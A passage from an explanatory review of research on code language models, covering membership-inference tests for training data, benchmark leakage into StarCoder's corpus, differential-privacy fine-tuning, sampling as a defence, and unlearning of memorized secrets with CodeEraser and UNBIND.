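Another of their results suggests a problem with the comparison itself. Perplexity had an AUC of 0.388 on StarCoder, worse than guessing, because the non-members tended to be more predictable to the model than its own training data. The non-members came from GitHub repositories created since the start of 2023 with at least 20 stars. They were probably a different kind of code, predictable enough to outweigh any effect of membership.

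Li, Wei and colleagues made the most thorough comparison so far in *Are AI Coders Snitches?* (2025) and extended it in 2026. They tested nine methods on eight code models, using functions from public pre-training corpora as members and functions from 2024 or later as non-members. They left out Gotcha because its surrogate needs known training data, which companies rarely release. On Python, CodeMI had an average AUC of 0.511, AdvPrompt-MIA 0.565 and plain perplexity 0.612.

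AdvPrompt-MIA performed much better on fine-tuning data than on pre-training data. With StarCoder2 7B, Jiang and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.91 or 0.92 on fine-tuning data, while Li and colleagues measured 0.587 on the same model's pre-training data. The two groups used different code, but a gap this large makes it very doubtful that Gotcha's results would hold for pre-training.

Only ReCaLL, which other researchers had developed for ordinary text, did much better. It measures how the probability the model assigns to a function changes when the prompt begins with a few functions that the model never trained on. Its average AUC was 0.796. With the cut-off set to flag 5% of non-members, it flagged 28% of members. At that cut-off, if a tenth of the candidates were members, fewer than four in ten flags would be correct.

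Even that result may overstate how well ReCaLL detects membership. The functions that ReCaLL shows the model first came from the same recent code as the non-members, and they share longer sequences of tokens with the non-members than with the members. Taking these functions from other repositories made almost no difference (0.829 against 0.830 on StarCoder2 7B), but that code was recent too. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this test doesn't separate the effect of membership from that of the code's age.

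They also measured the effect of age directly by keeping the models and the members fixed and replacing the non-members with newer code. The average AUC of perplexity rose from 0.578 with the original non-members to 0.629 with code from late 2025 and 0.738 with code from 2026. Newer non-members can't make a test better at detecting members, so the increase must have come from its ability to tell old code from new. The Code Llama results may also reflect the age of the code. Perplexity did better on the two versions of Code Llama than on any of the other models, although no public document confirms that Code Llama trained on the supposed members.

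Detection is even harder when the code has been edited, which matters to a developer whose current file differs from the version a company collected. When Li and colleagues renamed variables and rewrote some statements in the training-set code, perplexity's AUC on StarCoder2 7B fell from 0.608 to 0.466 and ReCaLL's fell from 0.830 to 0.699.

### Looking up the answer

When a model's makers publish its training data, a developer can search it instead of running a membership test. *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025), a study from Lo's group, searched StarCoder's pre-training data for problems that researchers use to evaluate code models. A program compared 83 sets of problems with the data, 1.7 trillion pairs in all, and picked out 6,643 pairs with similar wording. Eight people then checked these by hand, with two people checking each pair.

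On average, 4.8% of the problems in the Python sets were in the training data, 2.8% in the Java sets and 0.7% in the C and C++ sets. QuixBugs, a collection of small programs with bugs to fix, was entirely in the training data. The leaks also distorted evaluations. The 7-billion-parameter StarCoder's success rate was 4.9 times as high on leaked APPS problems as on the rest of APPS.

Whether a program counts as part of the training data depends, as with memorization, on what counts as the same code. Zhou and colleagues counted copies with renamed variables or small edits, and found 10.8% of APPS in StarCoder's data. Jiang and colleagues searched the newer corpus behind StarCoder2 for exact copies of APPS programs and found none. Both results can be right because the corpora differ, but an exact search would have missed any edited copies. Some of the APPS programs that Jiang and colleagues used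 as non-members may therefore have been in StarCoder2's pre-training data in edited form.

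## Reducing leakage before and after training

Much of the advice in the 2024 memorization study concerns the training data, because a model can't memorize a password that isn't in it. Yang and colleagues want platforms such as GitHub to let developers declare whether anyone may train on their code, either in a file in the repository or in their account settings. A developer could then allow training on a project's main branch, for example, but not on a branch of unfinished experiments. The researchers advise companies that collect code to avoid code with strict or unclear licences and to remove personal details and secrets. They also recommend deleting duplicates, because the snippets that appeared most often in CodeParrot's training data were also the ones it repeated most often.

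Deleting every file that contains sensitive strings would remove about 18% of the files in CodeParrot's training data. Chu and colleagues scanned the data with detect-secrets, the tool that the 2024 study had used on the model's outputs, and found strings such as email addresses, IP addresses and keys in 939,665 of 5.3 million files. The StarCoder and InCoder teams searched for email addresses and replaced them instead of deleting whole files.

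One StarCoder output shows the limits of this approach. It lists addresses for receiving four cryptocurrencies, followed by a contact email at example.com. Yang and colleagues found the same text on GitHub with a different email, so they believe the filter had replaced the real one. StarCoder reproduced the cryptocurrency addresses unchanged. This leak may have done no harm, since the owner probably published the addresses to receive payments. But this kind of filter misses any secret that nobody has written a search pattern for. The replacement also did little to hide the email, because anyone can find the original page by searching for the surrounding text, as the group did.

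Yang and colleagues also suggest that companies check whether an output is likely to be memorized and, if so, tell the user where it came from and who holds the copyright. A check for identical text would miss the copies that Meeus and colleagues detected only by running the code. Yang's group also wants developers to be able to find out whether a dataset contains their code and to withdraw their consent. The company would then have to remove the code from both the dataset and its models, and someone would have to certify the removal.

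### Adding noise during training

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. Suppose D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one example, M is the training procedure and S is any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

where δ is a very small allowance for failure. The number ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, adding an example can raise the probability of any result by about 11%, ignoring δ. At ε = 1, it can multiply the probability by 2.7, and at ε = 10 by about 22,000.

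A developer can reduce leakage by changing how the model learns. For each example, the training program computes a gradient, which describes how the parameters should change to predict that example better. The program shrinks any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, averages the gradients and adds random noise before it adjusts the model. With a limit of 0.5, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a tenth of its size. This limits how much a file with an unusual password can shift the model towards predicting that password, and the noise hides much of the remaining effect.

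In the Gotcha paper, Yang and colleagues called this kind of training extremely expensive and possibly infeasible for models like CodeGPT. Two groups have since used it to fine-tune much larger code models, using LoRA to reduce the number of weights they train.

In *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter completion model on private code from their employer, the programming-tools company JetBrains. They trained one version normally and another with differential privacy. A membership test had an AUC of 0.901 on the ordinary version and 0.606 on the differentially private one. The differentially private version achieved 92% of the ordinary version's improvement in how closely completions matched the real code, and 70% of its improvement in ratings by another language model.

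The formal guarantee contributes very little to this result. The privacy budget was about 30, which allows one example to multiply the probability of an outcome by roughly 10 trillion. Grigorenko and colleagues acknowledge that theoretical work usually aims for 10 or less, and they rely on the measured AUC instead. But the private model trained on 80,000 examples and the ordinary one on 8 million. The group did not train an ordinary model on the same 80,000, so part of the drop in AUC may come from the shorter training rather than the noise.

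Catal, Rani and Gall (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, measured copying directly and trained the private and ordinary versions on the same data. They fine-tuned six code models on 25 recent Python repositories, then gave each model the first 50 tokens of 3,000 training snippets and sampled five continuations. They counted exact and near-exact matches, excluding snippets the model could already complete before fine-tuning. Even at ε = 10, their weakest privacy setting, copying fell by about 70% for licences and nearly 100% for import statements. It fell by only about 20% for control flow, the conditions and loops that contain much of a program's logic.

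HumanEval scores did not change significantly, although a statistical test on six models would detect only a very consistent change. Training time didn't change significantly either, which weakens the objection about extra computation, at least for fine-tuning.

Both studies protect only the fine-tuning data. The JetBrains model had already trained on more than 4 trillion tokens of public code, and the method does not protect developers whose repositories were in that data. The guarantee also applies to each example separately, so if the same key appears in ten examples, the privacy budget for that key is ten times as large.

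### Changing how the model picks tokens

Yang and colleagues tried only one defence in the Gotcha paper. They switched from beam search to top-k sampling, which cut Gotcha's AUC from 0.98 to 0.59. Gotcha then flagged 64% of members and 52% of non-members. At temperatures of 1 or below, CodeGPT's completions stayed about as close to the true code as they were with beam search.

It's unclear why the test failed. Gotcha's classifier is trained on a surrogate model's completions, and the group does not say whether they sampled those completions too and retrained the classifier. If they didn't, the classifier was trained on beam-search output but tested on sampled output. A tester might regain some of the lost accuracy by retraining the classifier on sampled completions, or by sending each prompt many times and using the most common completion.

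The scores are also suspiciously uniform. The group lists seven settings, one of them twice, with k between 10 and 100 and temperatures between 0.1 and 2. Both error rates and the AUC are identical to two decimal places in all seven. But the completions' similarity to the true code fell from 0.63 at the lowest temperature to 0.36 at the highest, so a classifier that uses them should give at least slightly different results. Yang and colleagues conclude that k and temperature don't matter, but a mistake in the experiment could produce the same pattern.

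Even if sampling defeats Gotcha, it doesn't prevent copying. The memorization study used top-k sampling, and CodeParrot still produced 40,125 distinct snippets from its training data. A company that switched to sampling might therefore make it harder for developers to discover that it had trained on their code, while its model kept reproducing that code.

### How CodeEraser removes secrets

Cleaning the data doesn't change a model that is already trained. Machine unlearning is meant to stop such a model from reproducing chosen data without retraining it from scratch. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse, adjusting the parameters to make the chosen text less likely. Applying it to a whole file to remove one password also makes the model worse at writing the ordinary code around the password.

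Chu and colleagues designed CodeEraser to treat the secret and the surrounding code differently.

1. The developer runs detect-secrets on the file to find the sensitive strings. In their example, `user_config = {'email': 'daniel@gmail.com', 'password': 'ABC'}`, these are `daniel@gmail.com` and `ABC`. The surrounding code is the same line with a placeholder for each.
2. CodeEraser raises the model's loss on the secrets. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a text. If the probability of `ABC` falls from 0.9 to 0.01, the loss rises from about 0.1 to 4.6.
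3. It lowers the loss on the surrounding code, so that the model can still write a settings block like this one.
4. It compares the new model's predictions with the original's. It pushes them apart on the secrets and keeps them close on a retained set of other, harmless code.

The training program minimizes the sum of these parts:

Total = −L(s) + γ·L(c) + λ·[α·K(r) − K(s)]

Here s stands for the secrets, c for the surrounding code and r for the retained code. L is the loss, and K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's predictions have moved from the original's. Because of the minus signs, the total falls as the model gets worse at predicting the secrets and moves further from its old predictions about them. The weights γ, λ and α balance the terms, and Chu and colleagues set them to 0.5, 0.1 and 1. They alternate between the secrets and the retained code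 during training so that neither dominates.

### What CodeEraser achieved

Chu and colleagues measure memorization by giving the model the true text before each token of a sensitive string and calculating how often its top prediction is correct. They count the string as memorized if this accuracy exceeds the model's average on code outside its training data. That average was 46% for the small CodeParrot. By this standard, the small CodeParrot and a 350-million-parameter version of CodeGen had each memorized sensitive strings in about 7% of the training samples.

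That figure doesn't mean either model would write out all those secrets, because a model that guesses half the tokens of a key, seeing the true text before each guess, can't reproduce the key by itself. For the unlearning experiments, the group chose secrets that the models had memorized much better, with at least 90% of tokens correct.

They erased 32 samples at a time from five models and compared CodeEraser with gradient ascent alone and with gradient ascent plus a constraint on retained code. The table shows how far memorization fell, averaged over four measures, and how much of its HumanEval performance each model kept.

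| Model | Reduction: ascent, constrained, CodeEraser | Performance kept: ascent, constrained, CodeEraser |
|---|---|---|
| CodeParrot, 110 million | 86.85%, 89.69%, 90.82% | 64.08%, 74.77%, 102.10% |
| CodeParrot, 1.5 billion | 89.54%, 90.48%, 92.01% | 55.38%, 50.11%, 88.96% |
| CodeGen, 350 million | 88.29%, 90.75%, 82.96% | 87.76%, 79.25%, 96.78% |
| CodeGen, 2 billion | 91.21%, 92.55%, 86.11% | 89.23%, 86.98%, 94.82% |
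| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 83.55%, 89.16%, 93.89% | 71.44%, 85.83%, 99.99% |

The result for Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, is the most informative because the model is by far the strongest of the five. CodeEraser reduced its memorization by 93.89%, took about 47 seconds per sample and left its coding scores almost unchanged. The paper's introduction gives the share of performance retained as 99.00%, but the scores in its results work out to 99.99%.

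CodeParrot's 88.96% reflects a small absolute drop. Its first attempt was correct on 4.34% of the problems before unlearning and 3.86% after, a difference of less than one problem out of 164.

CodeEraser removed less memorization than the simpler methods on both CodeGen models. Chu and colleagues argue that a method only needs to bring memorization below the threshold, and that reducing it further can damage the model.

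Scale is a more serious limit. When Chu and colleagues erased samples from CodeParrot all at once, its coding scores held up with 128 or fewer but fell noticeably with 256 or 512. By the group's count, the small CodeParrot had memorized sensitive strings in 376,740 samples. CodeEraser also can't erase what detect-secrets doesn't find, and they acknowledge that the tool's search patterns cover only some kinds of secret.

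### Whether the secrets are gone

The threshold for "forgotten" is the same average, measured on unseen code. For the CodeParrot and CodeGen models, that code was in languages they had not trained on, such as Ruby, PHP, Rust and Lua, although the secrets came from Python files. For Qwen2.5-Coder, it came from two sets of programming problems. So the threshold doesn't appear to be the kind of matched comparison that Cooper and colleagues propose, which would use new emails and keys in Python files.

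The mismatch makes the threshold stricter in one way, because a Python model should predict Ruby less well than new Python. But it also makes the threshold more lenient, because ordinary code in any language is much easier to predict than a random key. The smaller CodeGen model passed by guessing 45% of the secret tokens correctly, below the 49% threshold. That rate would be far too high for a random key, though perhaps not for an email address.

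Counting only the most likely tokens can also miss a secret that the model can still output. Suppose a password has three tokens and, after unlearning, the model ranks each of them second, with probability 0.3. The model would score zero on this measure, but someone who sampled 100 completions would have about a 94% chance of seeing the whole password. Chu and colleagues did not test for this, because they always took the most likely output.

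A stricter standard is that the treated model should behave the same way as a model retrained without the data. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) points out that existing gradient-ascent methods are designed for measured forgetting, not for this standard.

*UNBIND* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) did make such a comparison. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on two datasets, each with 300 Python examples to be forgotten, and scored how closely its continuations overlapped with the originals. On the first dataset, the score was 0.48 before unlearning, 0.39 after CodeEraser and 0.09 for a model fine-tuned without the examples. On the second, CodeEraser lowered it only from 0.153 to 0.149, compared with 0.087 for the model fine-tuned without the examples. Shan and colleagues wanted to remove whole programs, whereas CodeEraser deliberately preserves everything except the secrets,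 so their result is little evidence of how well it removes passwords. It does suggest that CodeEraser won't help a developer who wants a licensed function removed.

Their own method, UNBIND, reduced the score to 0.004 on both datasets. It alters the model's internal calculations during generation whenever they resemble those for the unwanted code, and leaves the weights unchanged. That could suit a company that runs the model on its own servers, but if the company published the weights, anyone could run the model without UNBIND.

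Other research suggests that unlearned data may remain in a model that no longer produces it. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that private information can be recovered from the scores a model assigns to possible next tokens, without further training or access to its internal workings. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) notes that harmless later fine-tuning can bring back content that unlearning seemed to have removed. In its own experiment on a small model that had memorized one sentence, five published unlearning methods all left an internal trace of the memorization. Chu and colleagues did not try to recover the secrets they had erased, so their results don't show whether CodeEraser resists such attempts.

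*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that compressing a model to make it cheaper to run can also reactivate unlearned knowledge. The survey finds that current unlearning methods can't handle removal requests that arrive one after another, as they would if developers could withdraw consent at any time.

The owner of a leaked password or key can revoke it, which is a more reliable remedy because the memorized copy then no longer works. That doesn't work for a licensed function, and few people would change their email address because a model had memorized it.
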